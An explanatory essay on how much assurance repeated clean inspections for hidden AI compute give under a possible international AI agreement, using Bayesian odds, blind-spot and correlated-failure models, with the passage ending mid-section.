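# Why repeated clean inspections of AI compute give diminishing assurance

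## Inspections for hidden AI compute and what a clean result shows

Compute is processing power, which in practice means large numbers of specialised chips in data centres. An inspection for hidden AI compute is a search for a computing facility that its owner has kept secret, to check whether anyone is breaking an international agreement on AI. No such agreement is in force, but researchers have drafted several, and the drafts rely heavily on controlling the hardware.

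If inspectors search for a secret facility and find nothing, that is evidence that none exists, because they would have had some chance of finding a real one. It isn't proof, so the verifier (the state or international body that does the checking) will want to search again. There are good reasons to think that a tenth search adds much less assurance than the first, and that after enough searches of one kind, another of the same kind adds almost none. Estimating how much less requires some probability theory and a clear idea of what the inspectors would do.

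### Why checking declared sites is not enough

A government that limits its own AI work may fall behind a rival that secretly carries on. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the American research organisation RAND, observe that states may refuse any limit that carries this risk. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, compare the situation to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two parties who would both gain from cooperation fail to cooperate because neither can rely on the other. Verification can make agreement workable in some of these cases by giving each side reliable information about the other's conduct.

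Inspectors visit the data centres a state has declared and check whether the chips inside are doing only what the agreement allows. Baker and colleagues separate this task from establishing that nobody has hidden data centres or large scattered collections of chips. Success at one does not make up for failure at the other, because a government could open every declared building to inspectors, pass every check, and still train a forbidden model in an undeclared one. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), a catalogue of 28 ways to police limits on AI research, opens with covert projects because parties to an agreement may continue prohibited work in secret.

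The search for hidden sites may also be the weakest part of enforcement. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) divide enforcement into supervising the chips already under control, keeping new chips from escaping control, and detecting hidden capacity. They argue that detection fails first as the amount of compute needed for a violation falls, because smaller sites look more like ordinary buildings and there are more ordinary buildings to rule out. Yet the eight proposals they compare give more attention to supervising controlled sites. They add that if the verifier could track every new chip from the factory onward, inspectors would need to search for hidden sites only once, when the agreement began, though they would have to rely on searches again if tracking failed. They think such tracking is technically feasible today because so few firms can make the chips, but their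 analysis leaves out legal, commercial and sovereignty obstacles.

Searching for hidden AI compute is conceivable only because the hardware is bulky. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief by the United Nations' Scientific Advisory Board, gives reasons for building verification around compute, including that frontier AI requires it (training compute has roughly doubled every six months for a decade) and that large clusters of machines are easier to monitor than data or algorithms.

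A hidden facility is an undeclared site with enough AI chips to break an agreement's limits. The number of chips needed depends on the agreement. Baker and colleagues have in mind thousands of chips running for months. Harack and colleagues deliberately assume a harder case for the verifier, in which developers will be able to train a large model across several distant data centres with little loss of efficiency, so fairly small sites matter too.

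### What an inspection round could consist of

An inspection round is one complete search, using site visits, remote sensing or both. Its result is clean if the search finds no sign of a hidden facility.

Visits to declared data centres are the most familiar component. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes inspectors matching each chip's identifying number against the declared inventory, reading the chips' activity logs, checking total computing power against the agreed ceiling, and looking for tampering. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) would have inspectors count the chips and install security cameras, chiefly to make sure that declared chips stay where they are. The *Summary* (2026) of that work by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research non-profit,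 suggests an arrangement like START, the nuclear arms treaty. That treaty's successor, New START, allowed 18 on-site inspections a year, as Wasil and colleagues note.

Inspecting a declared site gives only indirect evidence about hidden facilities. Inspectors can notice, for example, that 4,000 chips on the inventory are missing from the racks, and ask where they went. This check cannot detect chips that were never on an inventory.

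Challenge inspections target places under suspicion, and the model for them is the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, whose rules let a member state call for an inspection at short notice. Koopmanschap and Barten count challenge inspections in six of their eight proposals, but class them as a way to monitor facilities already under control. To help find hidden facilities, the right to inspect must cover any suspect building, declared or not, and someone must use it. In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, which draws on a database of 99 compliance mechanisms from 33 arms-control treaties, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari warn that formal challenge inspections have tended to go unused when the suspected violator is backed by a great power. They propose triggering inspections automatically when monitoring shows an anomaly in computing activity, so that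 no government has to make the accusation.

Satellites can search places that inspectors are not allowed to enter. Wasil and colleagues describe commercial images sharp enough to show specialised cooling units, and infrared sensors that detect the heat of working chips. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably detect facilities above about 10 megawatts, which corresponds to roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents (an H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip). Satellites might miss smaller facilities.

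Another way to look for hidden compute is to measure the electricity flowing into a building, which gives a rough estimate of the computing done there. The measurements might come from devices on the grid, with the host's consent, or from grid data that a foreign intelligence service has stolen. Wasil and colleagues expect such coarse readings to reveal only large violations. Five of the eight proposals include power monitoring, and six include satellites.

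Specialists disagree about how much to rely on searches for hidden compute. Scher and Thiergart think secret data centres may be difficult to detect and would rather track chips through the supply chain. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a supplement to six other layers of verification. Wasil and colleagues think no single method is foolproof and would combine several so that one covers another's weaknesses.

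### No inspectorate exists yet

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no international inspection regime for AI compute, judging by both what governments have announced and how specialists write about the subject.

The closest step so far toward inspections is a dialogue between the United States and China on "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. The two governments agreed to it in September, as Berkowitz reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Their announcements, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), provide for an exchange of views on risks and benefits and a channel to report incidents. The quoted terms include no inspections. In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected the two sides to compare methods of testing advanced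 models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik. None of this gives officials of one country access to buildings in the other, and the political mood does not favour such access. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* quotes President Trump as opposing "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology.

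No international AI inspectorate appears to exist yet. *Look to the Skies*, Regroup Playbook's newsletter on global governance, lists a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance as the United Nations' steps so far. The General Assembly was due to hold an informal meeting on AI on 15 December, and Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* described the power to enforce rules as still unsettled. Andersson Sundén and colleagues refer throughout to a "future" AI treaty, and Uppsala University's *Who Watches?*, a companion study of treaty inspectors, recommends laying the groundwork for an international AI inspectorate in the long term.

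The United States restricts chips on its own authority. Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) describes a November 2026 rule that requires a licence to supply advanced chips to overseas data centres that give Chinese customers large amounts of computing power. The rule requires sellers to know their customers, but it does not provide for searches for facilities whose owners never applied for a licence.

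If governments signed a treaty soon, they would have to rely on fairly old-fashioned searches. Harack and colleagues rate rules on data-centre computation as unverifiable if states adopted them today, but verifiable after five years of serious effort. Scher and Thiergart say that most of the mechanisms they survey need years of research, but that physical inspections could begin at once. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a LessWrong post by a self-described non-expert, concludes that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on other means, such as inspectors and satellites. A verifier would then be repeating imperfect searches and trying to judge how much assurance a run of clean results gives.

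### A clean site and a clean country

A team that spends a week inspecting one warehouse and finds no hidden AI compute has good evidence about that warehouse. But an agreement covers the whole country, and the team has hardly any evidence about that, because a hidden facility could be in any of thousands of other buildings.

The quantity that captures this is the detection probability, d: the chance that one inspection round finds a hidden facility if there is one. It has two ingredients. Coverage, c, is the chance that the round looks in the right place, supposing a facility exists. Thoroughness, t, is the chance that inspectors recognise the facility once they are looking at it. In the simplest case

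d = c × t.

If a round of inspections is more thorough in some places than in others, the verifier calculates the chance that it finds the facility, if one exists, as d = w₁t₁ + w₂t₂ + …, with one term for each place. Each w is the probability that the facility, if it exists, is at that place, and each t is the chance that the round would find it there. For a place that nobody examines, t is zero.

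Suppose a hidden facility is equally likely to be in any of 1,000 buildings, and a visit to the right building has a 95% chance of exposing it. Visiting one building then has a detection probability of 0.001 × 0.95, or 0.095%. If a tip-off raises the chance that the facility is in a particular building to 40%, visiting that building has a detection probability of 38%. This is the argument for challenge visits, although a tip-off good enough to justify one will usually also have raised the verifier's suspicion that a facility exists.

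Nobody has measured c or t for a search of a whole country. Koopmanschap and Barten report one relevant figure from Epoch AI, a research group that catalogues AI hardware. Epoch used permits, company documents and satellite images to identify facilities that house 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. It could name the companies that own 15.7 million of the chips. An inspectorate should do better, because Epoch looked only for large, visible sites and had no right to enter them. But most of the owners were not trying to hide, which made Epoch's search easier.

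The value of d also depends on the size of the facility. A satellite search might have a high chance of finding a 50-megawatt site and a poor chance of finding a 3-megawatt one. A clean result is then good evidence that no large undeclared site exists, but weak evidence about small ones. If the agreement's limits make small sites dangerous, the relevant d is the chance of finding a small site.

### From a clean result to a probability

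A clean result updates an earlier estimate, so the calculation starts with a prior, p, which is the probability that a hidden facility exists, judged before counting the inspections. The prior might be based on the state's motives, on intelligence, or on a comparison of the number of chips produced with the number accounted for.

Suppose a verifier starts with a 10% probability that a country has a hidden facility, and each inspection round has a 50% chance of detecting one if it exists. These figures are illustrative, not estimates. Among 1,000 such countries, 100 would have a hidden facility, and inspectors would find 50 of them in the first round. The other 950 countries would come back clean, but 50 of those would still have a facility, so the probability after one clean round is 50/950, or 5.3%.

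Bayes' rule, the theorem that says how evidence should change a probability, gives the same answer in a form that is easier to extend. It uses odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if a facility exists ÷ chance of the evidence if none exists).

The prior odds are p/(1 − p), here 1 to 9. If a facility exists, a round comes back clean with probability 1 − d. If none exists, the round always comes back clean. The fraction in brackets is therefore 1 − d, here one half, so a clean round halves the odds to 1 to 18. That is a probability of 1/19, or 5.3% again.

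That last step assumes that inspectors always report a clean result when no facility exists, which is a simplification. Inspectors sometimes raise false alarms, perhaps over a cryptocurrency mine or an aluminium smelter. If the probability of a false alarm were f, the fraction would be (1 − d)/(1 − f), and a clean result would be slightly weaker evidence. With d at 50% and f at 10%, a clean result would multiply the odds by 0.56 instead of 0.5. A follow-up visit should clear up most false alarms, so the simpler formula is a reasonable starting point.

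Under Bayes' rule, a clean inspection of the warehouse, with a detection probability of 0.095%, lowers the 10% prior only to 9.99%. A clean visit on a strong tip-off, with a detection probability of 38%, would lower the same prior to 6.4%.

For repeated rounds, suppose that the inspections are independent and that d stays the same. A facility then escapes n rounds with probability (1 − d) multiplied by itself n times, so

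odds after n clean results = p/(1 − p) × (1 − d)ⁿ.

| Clean rounds | Odds of a hidden facility | Probability | Percentage points removed by the latest round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 9 | 10% | – |
| 1 | 1 to 18 | 5.3% | 4.7 |
| 2 | 1 to 36 | 2.7% | 2.6 |
| 3 | 1 to 72 | 1.4% | 1.3 |
| 5 | 1 to 288 | 0.35% | 0.34 |
| 10 | 1 to 9,216 | 0.011% | 0.011 |

The table is very reassuring, because ten clean inspections, each with only a 50% chance of detecting hidden compute, reduce its probability from 10% to about one in nine thousand. The quality of the inspections also matters a great deal. After five clean results, the probability would be 3.5% if d were 20%, and 0.004% if d were 80%. Inspections never entirely remove the effect of the prior. After one clean inspection, a verifier who started at 40% would be at 25%, while one who started at 10% would be at 5.3%, although both have seen the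 same evidence and halved their odds.

How many rounds are enough is a political question. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes the negotiations over a nuclear test ban in early 1963, when the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States asked for seven. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so either number would have left some doubt, and Daley reads both as political judgments about how much doubt a government should accept. The treaty the two countries signed later that year did not cover underground tests. In the running example, the remaining probability of hidden compute is 1.4% after three clean rounds and 0.09% after seven. The comparison is loose, since Daley's inspections were visits to particular places and not searches of a country, but it shows roughly how much doubt can be at stake in a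 dispute over a few inspections. Secretary of State George Shultz told the Senate in 1988 that there was "no such thing as absolute, 100 percent verification", in testimony on a later missile treaty quoted by Harack and colleagues.

### What independence means

The table depends on the word "independent", which has an exact meaning here. Inspections are independent if, given that a hidden facility exists, one miss does not change the chance of the next miss. In symbols,

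P(second round misses | facility exists, first round missed) = P(second round misses | facility exists) = 1 − d,

and likewise for every later round, whatever the earlier ones missed.

The multiplication in the table requires misses to be independent only under the condition "given that a facility exists". Without that condition, the results of successive rounds are always linked. In the running example, the first round has a 95% chance of coming back clean: 90% because there is no facility, and another 5% because there is one and the round misses it. After a clean first round, the chance that the second will also be clean rises to 97.4%, because the verifier now has more reason to think that there is no facility.

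Different inspectors, dates and budgets do not guarantee that inspections are independent. Two teams that have never met will still miss the same bunker if both rely on satellite pictures of roofs. Inspections are independent only if escaping the first round does not make a facility more likely to escape the second. Often it does, because successive searches share blind spots, the people hiding the facility adapt, or they are using a method of concealment that nobody on the verifier's side has thought of.

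### Two senses of diminishing assurance

Even in the table's ideal case, the benefit of each clean round seems to shrink. The first round lowers the probability by 4.7 percentage points, the third by 1.3, and the tenth by about a hundredth of a point. This happens because a probability cannot fall below zero, and once it is small, each clean round removes roughly the fraction d of what remains.

Each clean round in the table is equally strong evidence, because the tenth halves the odds just as the first does. Statisticians often measure the weight of evidence by the logarithm of the factor that multiplies the odds, and in base 2 each clean round contributes one bit. The drops in percentage points shrink partly because of where the verifier starts. A verifier who started at 90% would see the probability fall to 82%, then 69%, 53%, 36% and 22%, with the drops growing for the first four rounds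 before they shrink.

Each clean round lowers the probability of hidden compute by fewer percentage points than the last. That may be a reason to stop if each round costs the same and the remaining probability is tolerable, but it is no reason to distrust the formula. A verifier whose inspections are independent can reach any level of confidence short of certainty by continuing. In the running example, four clean rounds bring the probability below 1%, and seven bring it below 0.1%.

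The more serious claim is that each clean result is weaker evidence than the last. A later result multiplies the odds of hidden compute by a number closer to one, and may eventually leave them almost unchanged. Suppose that a facility with hidden compute that escaped detection in the first round has a 75% chance of escaping the second, rather than the 50% it would have if the rounds were independent. The second clean result then multiplies the odds by 0.75, and the verifier ends with a 4.0% probability of hidden compute instead of 2.7%. A verifier who kept multiplying by one half would be overconfident after two rounds, and the error would grow with every clean result as long as escaping earlier rounds made a facility more likely to escape the next than independence implies.

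## Blind spots that successive inspections share

A facility that escaped the first round of inspections probably did so for a reason that will usually still apply in the second. If analysts search satellite pictures for cooling equipment, they will miss a site with no visible cooling equipment every time. Inspectors will also keep missing a site that is not on the list of places to visit, or one on a military base that the host government keeps closed. Analysts may also pass over a building year after year because they assume that nobody would train AI there.

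Better equipment does not always remove the obstacle. Drones and aircraft take sharper pictures than satellites, as Koopmanschap and Barten point out, but the pictures still show only the outside of a building, and a government can refuse overflight. A project can avoid power monitoring by generating its own electricity. A government that refused access for one inspection will probably refuse it for the next.

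A method's blind spot, b, is the share of possible hidden facilities that the method cannot find no matter how often inspectors repeat it. Some facilities are harder to find than others, and those in the blind spot are the extreme case.

### When detectability varies

The ten-round table for independent inspections uses the same 50% chance of detection per round for every possible hidden facility. In reality, d varies with a facility's size and other factors, and the verifier doesn't know which kind of facility to expect, so the calculation has to average over the possibilities.

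Suppose that half of the possible facilities are easy to find (d = 90%) and half are hard (d = 10%). The first round then has a 50% chance of finding a facility that exists, as in the running example. An easy facility has a 1% chance of escaping two rounds, and a hard one has an 81% chance. The average chance of escape is therefore 41% after two rounds, and it is still 17% after ten. If d were 50% for every facility, those chances would be 25% and 0.1%.

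The gap arises because each miss makes it more likely that the facility is hard to find. After one miss, it is nine times as likely to be hard to find as easy, so the second round has only an 18% chance of finding it. The rounds would be independent if the verifier knew whether the facility was easy or hard to find, but they are not independent when the verifier assumes only that a facility exists.

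In general, if a facility keeps the same d from round to round,

P(n misses | facility exists) = average of (1 − d)ⁿ ≥ (1 − average d)ⁿ.

The inequality is a case of Jensen's inequality. On a curve that bends upward, the average height of several points is at least the height of the curve at their average position. The curve (1 − d)ⁿ bends upward for two or more rounds. For a single round it is a straight line, so the two sides are equal and the verifier can use the average without error. For two rounds, the two sides differ by exactly the variance of d, a measure of how widely d is spread. In the example, the variance is 0.16, which is the difference between 0.25 and 0.41.

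So a verifier who puts the average d into the independent formula will overstate the assurance from a run of clean results whenever d varies, and will never understate it. The size of the error depends on how d varies, and the verifier can learn little about that from a first-round detection probability of 50%.

### A blind spot of 20%

Suppose the inspection method cannot detect 20% of possible hidden facilities, and each round has a 62.5% chance of finding any given one of the rest. If a hidden facility exists, the first round still has a 50% chance of finding it (0.8 × 62.5%).

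Suppose, as before, that 100 of 1,000 countries have a hidden facility, and that 20 of those facilities are in the blind spot. Inspectors who keep searching will eventually find nearly all of the other 80, but they will never find the 20. Those 20 countries will always come back clean, along with the 900 that have no facility. The share of clean countries with a hidden facility therefore falls towards 20 in 920, or 2.17%, but never below it, however many rounds of inspection there are.

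The same result in symbols, writing d₁ for the detection probability outside the blind spot, is

odds after n clean results = p/(1 − p) × [b + (1 − b)(1 − d₁)ⁿ].

As n grows, the second term in the brackets shrinks towards zero and the first stays where it is. The odds therefore approach b times the prior odds, and the probability approaches

floor = pb/(pb + 1 − p).

With p at 10% and b at 20%, this is 0.02/0.92, or 2.17%. The estimate is already 2.24% after five clean rounds. After ten, it is about 200 times the figure the independent formula gives.

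The floor does not depend on the inspectors' thoroughness, d₁. Raising d₁ from 62.5% to 95% would lower the probability after one clean round from 5.3% to 2.6%, but a hundred more clean rounds would still leave it at 2.17%. An endless series of these clean rounds provides log₂(1/b), or 2.3 bits, of evidence, where each bit halves the odds. Three independent clean rounds, each with a 50% chance of detection, would provide 3 bits.

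The result is worse if half of all possible facilities are undetectable and inspectors are certain to find the other half. The first round still has a 50% chance of finding a facility, but if it is clean, the probability that one exists falls to 5.3% and later rounds don't change it. Ten clean rounds can therefore leave the probability anywhere between 0.011% and 5.3%, even when each round would have had a 50% chance of finding the facility had it come first.

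### Detectability spread evenly

A sharp line between findable and unfindable facilities is a convenient simplification. Concealment could also come in degrees. Suppose instead that d is equally likely to have any value from 0 to 1. The average is again 50%, but the chance of n misses is now the area under the curve (1 − d)ⁿ between 0 and 1, which is

1/(n + 1).

Ten clean rounds multiply the odds by 1/11, from 1:9 to 1:99, which is a probability of exactly 1%. A verifier can in principle reach any level of confidence with enough clean rounds, because facilities with a d of exactly zero make up a vanishing share of the possibilities. But halving the odds means doubling n + 1, so a verifier with ten clean rounds needs eleven more. Getting the probability below 0.1% takes 111 clean rounds, whereas seven independent ones would be enough.

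The table compares the three models. Its last two columns give the chance that the next round finds an existing facility that earlier rounds missed.

| Clean rounds so far | Probability if rounds are independent | Probability with a 20% blind spot | Probability with d spread evenly | Next round's chance, 20% blind spot | Next round's chance, d spread evenly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 50% | 50% |
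| 1 | 5.3% | 5.3% | 5.3% | 37.5% | 33% |
| 2 | 2.7% | 3.4% | 3.6% | 22.5% | 25% |
| 3 | 1.4% | 2.6% | 2.7% | 10.9% | 20% |
| 5 | 0.35% | 2.2% | 1.8% | 1.8% | 14% |
| 10 | 0.011% | 2.2% | 1.0% | 0.01% | 8% |

In the first few rounds, the kind of variation the verifier assumes hardly affects the estimate. The two estimates stay within about 0.2 percentage points of each other until the fourth round, but by the tenth, one is more than twice the other.

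### What another round is worth

With a 20% blind spot, a facility that has escaped five rounds has about a 1.8% chance of being found in the sixth. The probability that a facility exists is only 2.2% after five clean rounds, so the sixth round has about a 1 in 2,500 chance of finding one, compared with 1 in 20 for the first. If every round costs the same, the average cost per discovery is more than a hundred times higher in the sixth round than in the first.

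If a hidden facility does remain after five clean rounds, there is a 97% chance that it is of the undetectable kind. After ten rounds the chance is 99.98%. The last five rounds barely change the probability that a hidden facility exists, which is a strong reason to spend the money for the next round on a different method.

The case for switching is weaker if d is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. After n misses, the next round then has a 1/(n + 2) chance of finding an existing facility. That chance is still 14% after five misses, so a cheap inspection might be worth repeating for years.

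A verifier can't tell from the clean results which of these situations applies. Suppose the verifier starts out thinking that a 20% blind spot and no blind spot are equally likely, with the same first-round detection probability in both cases. After ten clean rounds, the verifier should put the probability of the blind spot at 50.5%. The probability barely changes because most countries in the example have no hidden facility and would produce ten clean results either way. Evidence about b has to come from outside the inspection record, for instance from testing the method on facilities whose locations are already known.

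Those trials are also biased, because facilities with known locations are mostly ones that somebody managed to find or whose owners never tried to hide them. A method that finds 95% of these facilities could do far worse on those whose locations are unknown.

### A list of sites

Suppose a country has 1,000 buildings that are equally likely to hold a hidden facility, and inspectors have a list of 800 of them. In each round, the inspectors visit 100 listed buildings they haven't visited before, and a visit always detects the facility if it is there.

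Repeated inspections need not give diminishing assurance, as long as every round covers new buildings. In this example, inspectors visit 100 of 1,000 buildings each round. If a hidden facility exists, the first round has a 10% chance of finding it. By the eighth round, inspectors have ruled out 700 buildings and will visit 100 of the remaining 300, so the chance has risen to 33%. The probability that the country has a hidden facility falls from 10% to 9.1% after one clean round and to 2.17% after eight, with each drop slightly larger than the last.

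By the start of the ninth round, the inspectors have visited every building on the list. They can go back to all 800 every month for ten years, and if nobody moves anything in the meantime, the probability will stay at 2.17%. This is the same floor as for a 20% blind spot, even though every visit was perfect. The number of visits is a poor guide to assurance here, because the 96,000 repeat visits add nothing to the assurance from the first 800, which were all to different buildings.

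Whether the list of sites can grow depends on how inspectors compile it. The largest public catalogue of AI data centres starts from news, satellite imagery and earlier research, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*. That is sensible for a catalogue, but an inspectorate that worked the same way would keep missing the same sites, because a site absent from the news, the images and last year's list would not be added to this year's. Epoch acknowledges in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* that some data centres will be so obscure that no news report, rumour or database mentions them. It adds that many sites below 100 megawatts could together hold a significant amount of AI compute.

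An inspectorate could extend the list with sales records, which show where manufacturers and dealers sent their chips, but smugglers falsify those records. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts the computing capacity smuggled into China through 2025 at 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents, with 90% confidence. The median estimate is 660,000, roughly a third of all the AI compute in China. Indictments and investigative reporting account for nearly 300,000 of these, so more than half of the median estimate is undocumented and rests on inference.

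These figures show that hundreds of thousands of advanced chips can be shipped without appearing in official records. At roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents per 10 megawatts, the median estimate would fill 66 facilities of that size. The figures don't show how many chips inspectors would miss, because the shipments broke American export rules, which Beijing has no duty to enforce, and many of the chips may sit in ordinary data centres that China would declare under a treaty.

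Plan A, a proposal by the forecasting group AI Futures Project for a joint American and Chinese AI regime, starts from a much more complete list. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), written by a blogger who contributed some of the plan's text, reports the group's estimate that the two governments could trace 98.5% of existing chips through customer records and the size of big data centres. They would then move those chips to licensed sites open to each other's auditors. The group assumes that each side hides the remaining 1.5%.

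The 1.5% is a share of chips, while b, the blind spot, is a share of possible hidden facilities. A government that wanted to cheat would use the chips that nobody had traced. Audits of the licensed sites would miss a project built on those chips every time, so for this method b could be close to 100%, however small the untraced stock. The high tracing rate still limits how much a cheater could do. The group calculates that a country would need more than a decade to turn the hidden 1.5% into a decisive advantage, and the plan deals with that remainder by aiming to finish its work before then, rather than by visiting the licensed sites more often.

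### Facility size and satellite images

There is some evidence of how detectability varies with a facility's size, but none for other characteristics. The estimate that satellites reliably detect facilities above about 10 megawatts comes from a classifier that Joshua Clymer published in 2025 to identify data centres in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it found every facility in the sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four below, which had capacities of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 megawatts. According to a note in the data, one of the 0.5-megawatt facilities was a university cluster.

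Four small facilities are too few to establish that the detection probability below 10 megawatts is near zero, because a classifier that could find half of all such facilities would still miss all four about 6% of the time. The perfect score on large facilities is also hard to interpret, because Koopmanschap and Barten give neither the number of large facilities nor the total. With ten large facilities, the true detection rate could plausibly be as low as 74%, and with a hundred, as low as about 97%. The detection rate also doesn't account for false alarms, and a classifier that wrongly flagged thousands of warehouses would be of little help to inspectors.

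The 10-megawatt boundary is also uncertain. The largest facility that the classifier missed had 3.2 megawatts, and the sample contained nothing between that and 10, so detection could start to fail anywhere in that range. Koopmanschap and Barten stress that the figure depends on one piece of open research. That research shows that detection is possible at 10 megawatts, but better-equipped searchers, such as intelligence agencies, may well be able to find smaller facilities.

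There is a physical reason to expect a decline somewhere in this range. Chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, and the equipment that removes this heat is the main thing that makes a data centre recognisable from above.

- At 10,000 H100-equivalents (10 megawatts), a facility needs large water-cooled plant or arrays of cooling towers, which make economic sense only above 5 to 10 megawatts. The building itself can be as small as 2,000 square metres. Only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so the combination stands out.
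- At 1,000 H100-equivalents, air-cooled chillers are enough, and hospitals, hotels and supermarkets have the same ones.
- At 100 H100-equivalents, everything fits in a 12-metre container with air-conditioning units of a type found on 43% of American commercial buildings.

Electricity use also becomes less distinctive as facilities get smaller. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, which is probably an undercount, but inspectors could still work through that many. The estimate for data centres above 0.1 megawatts is 10,000 to 30,000, and a hidden facility of that size also blends in with millions of commercial customers that are not data centres.

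A satellite search is therefore close to the all-or-nothing case, with d near 1 for large undisguised sites and perhaps near 0 for small ones. Running the same classifier on the same picture again gives the same answer. A new picture of the same roof would usually give the same answer too, because the telltale equipment is still absent. If half of the possible hidden facilities were too small to detect, the first clean search would lower the probability of a hidden facility from 10% to 5.3%, and the next nine would barely lower it further.

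How much this blind spot matters depends on the agreement's limit on training compute. Koopmanschap and Barten compare draft treaties, four of which set a strict limit, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ arithmetic operations per model. A 3.2-megawatt site would hold about 3,200 H100-equivalents. If each sustained 400 trillion operations a second, around 40% of an H100's rated speed, the site would reach the lowest limit in nine days and the highest in about 25 years. A single site of that size is therefore of little concern under the loosest drafts, and satellites may have only a small blind spot. Under the strictest, the blind spot could include most of the places where a cheater would want to build.

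All of this concerns facilities that nobody was hiding. Koopmanschap and Barten think even deliberately concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents cannot be ruled out, though they consider the upper end of that range difficult to hide and describe the whole question as under-investigated.

### Common-cause failure

Engineers have long known the same problem as common-cause failure, in which one fault disables several components meant to back each other up. Darby (2011), in *Techniques to Evaluate the Importance of Common Cause Degradation*, a report from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, considers a stockpile of 1,000 nuclear weapons, each with a 10% chance of failing to work. If the failures are independent, about 100 weapons will fail, and the chance that 130 or more do is 0.13%. If one shared fault causes all the failures, either all 1,000 weapons fail or none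 do, so the chance that 130 or more fail is 10%. In both cases, any single weapon has the same 10% chance of failing a test.

Weapon safety estimates, like a verifier's confidence, depend on multiplying probabilities. Three subsystems guard against accidental detonation, and each is allowed a failure probability of one in a thousand. Designers reach the overall target of one in a billion by assuming that the three fail independently. If a fault that disables all three had a probability of one in a million, the true probability of failure would be a thousand times higher than the target.

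When inspectors notice that a part is ageing in many of the stockpile's weapons at once, Darby's procedure starts with the worst case. Engineers assume that every weapon with the ageing part will fail, and check whether the stockpile would still be reliable enough. If the required reliability is 90%, it would be as long as no more than 10% of the weapons have the ageing part. If more do, the engineers do a detailed evaluation that estimates failures from the common cause separately from independent failures.

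A verifier could screen inspections in the same way. For each thing that successive rounds have in common, such as an image archive or a site list, it would assume complete failure and estimate the share of possible hidden facilities that would then escape every round. That share is a worst-case value for b. With a 10% prior and a 1% tolerance, the floor is acceptable if b is no more than 9.1%. If the share is larger, the verifier needs the detailed evaluation, whose two estimates correspond to b and d₁ in the blind-spot formula. The share is harder to estimate for inspections than for weapons, because nobody can count the possible hidden facilities missing from a list the way an engineer can count the weapons that contain an ageing part.

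Software testing offers a closer parallel, because there too the evidence is a run of tests in which nothing happened. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, study how much confidence an assessor should have in a safety system that has passed every test. They use a model with two parameters, the chance that a test produces a failure and the chance, λ, that one failure follows another. In inspection terms a failure is a finding, the first parameter is d, and the chance of n misses in a row is

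(1 − d) × [1 − (1 − λ)d/(1 − d)]ⁿ⁻¹.

If λ equals d, this reduces to the independent formula. If λ is 1, it equals 1 − d for any n, so a thousand clean rounds give no more assurance than one. When d is 50%, λ is also the chance that a miss follows a miss. If λ is then 75%, the probability of a hidden facility after ten clean rounds is 0.42%, about 38 times the independent figure. Each result in this model depends only on the one before, so every clean round after the first multiplies the odds of a hidden facility by 0.75, and the probability keeps falling toward zero. But when facilities differ in how easy they are to find, the chance of another miss depends on the whole run of misses, and each further clean round is weaker evidence than the last.

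Salako and Zhao have the assessor state how confident they are that the tests are independent, so the assessor doesn't need to know λ. Their method gives the most pessimistic conclusion consistent with that confidence and the assessor's other stated beliefs. Salako and Zhao apply it to the protection system of a nuclear power plant and conclude that assuming independence can make an assessment "extremely optimistic".

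To apply a simplified version of their approach to the running example, suppose the verifier is 90% confident that the rounds are independent and gives the other 10% to the possibility that every round repeats the first. The chance that an existing facility escapes ten rounds is then 0.9 × 0.5¹⁰ + 0.1 × 0.5, or 5.1%, and the probability that a facility exists is 0.56%, about fifty times the figure for independent rounds. Nearly all of the increase comes from the 10% doubt, which has the same effect as a blind spot of 5%. Further clean rounds of the same kind would not remove that doubt, since they would look the same whether or not the rounds were independent.

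## How a hidden project changes between inspections

So far we have assumed that the hidden facility stays the same while inspectors look for it. In practice, the people running it can react to what they see of the inspections. A government with no hidden project at one inspection can start one before the next. A stock of chips that is too small to matter this year may be enough to break the agreement in five years, because developers will have learned to do more with fewer chips. Each of these changes weakens the evidence from a run of clean inspections in a different way, and a remedy for one may not address another.

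### Learning from the inspectors

Inspectors can't search a site without revealing their methods. A host government that escorts a team around a data centre sees which rooms the team enters, what instruments it carries and which records it asks for. If the people running a hidden facility learn this and act on it, the next round of inspections is less likely to find the facility.

Write dₜ for the chance that round t finds a facility that escaped all the earlier rounds. The chance of n misses in a row is then the product

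(1 − d₁) × (1 − d₂) × … × (1 − dₙ).

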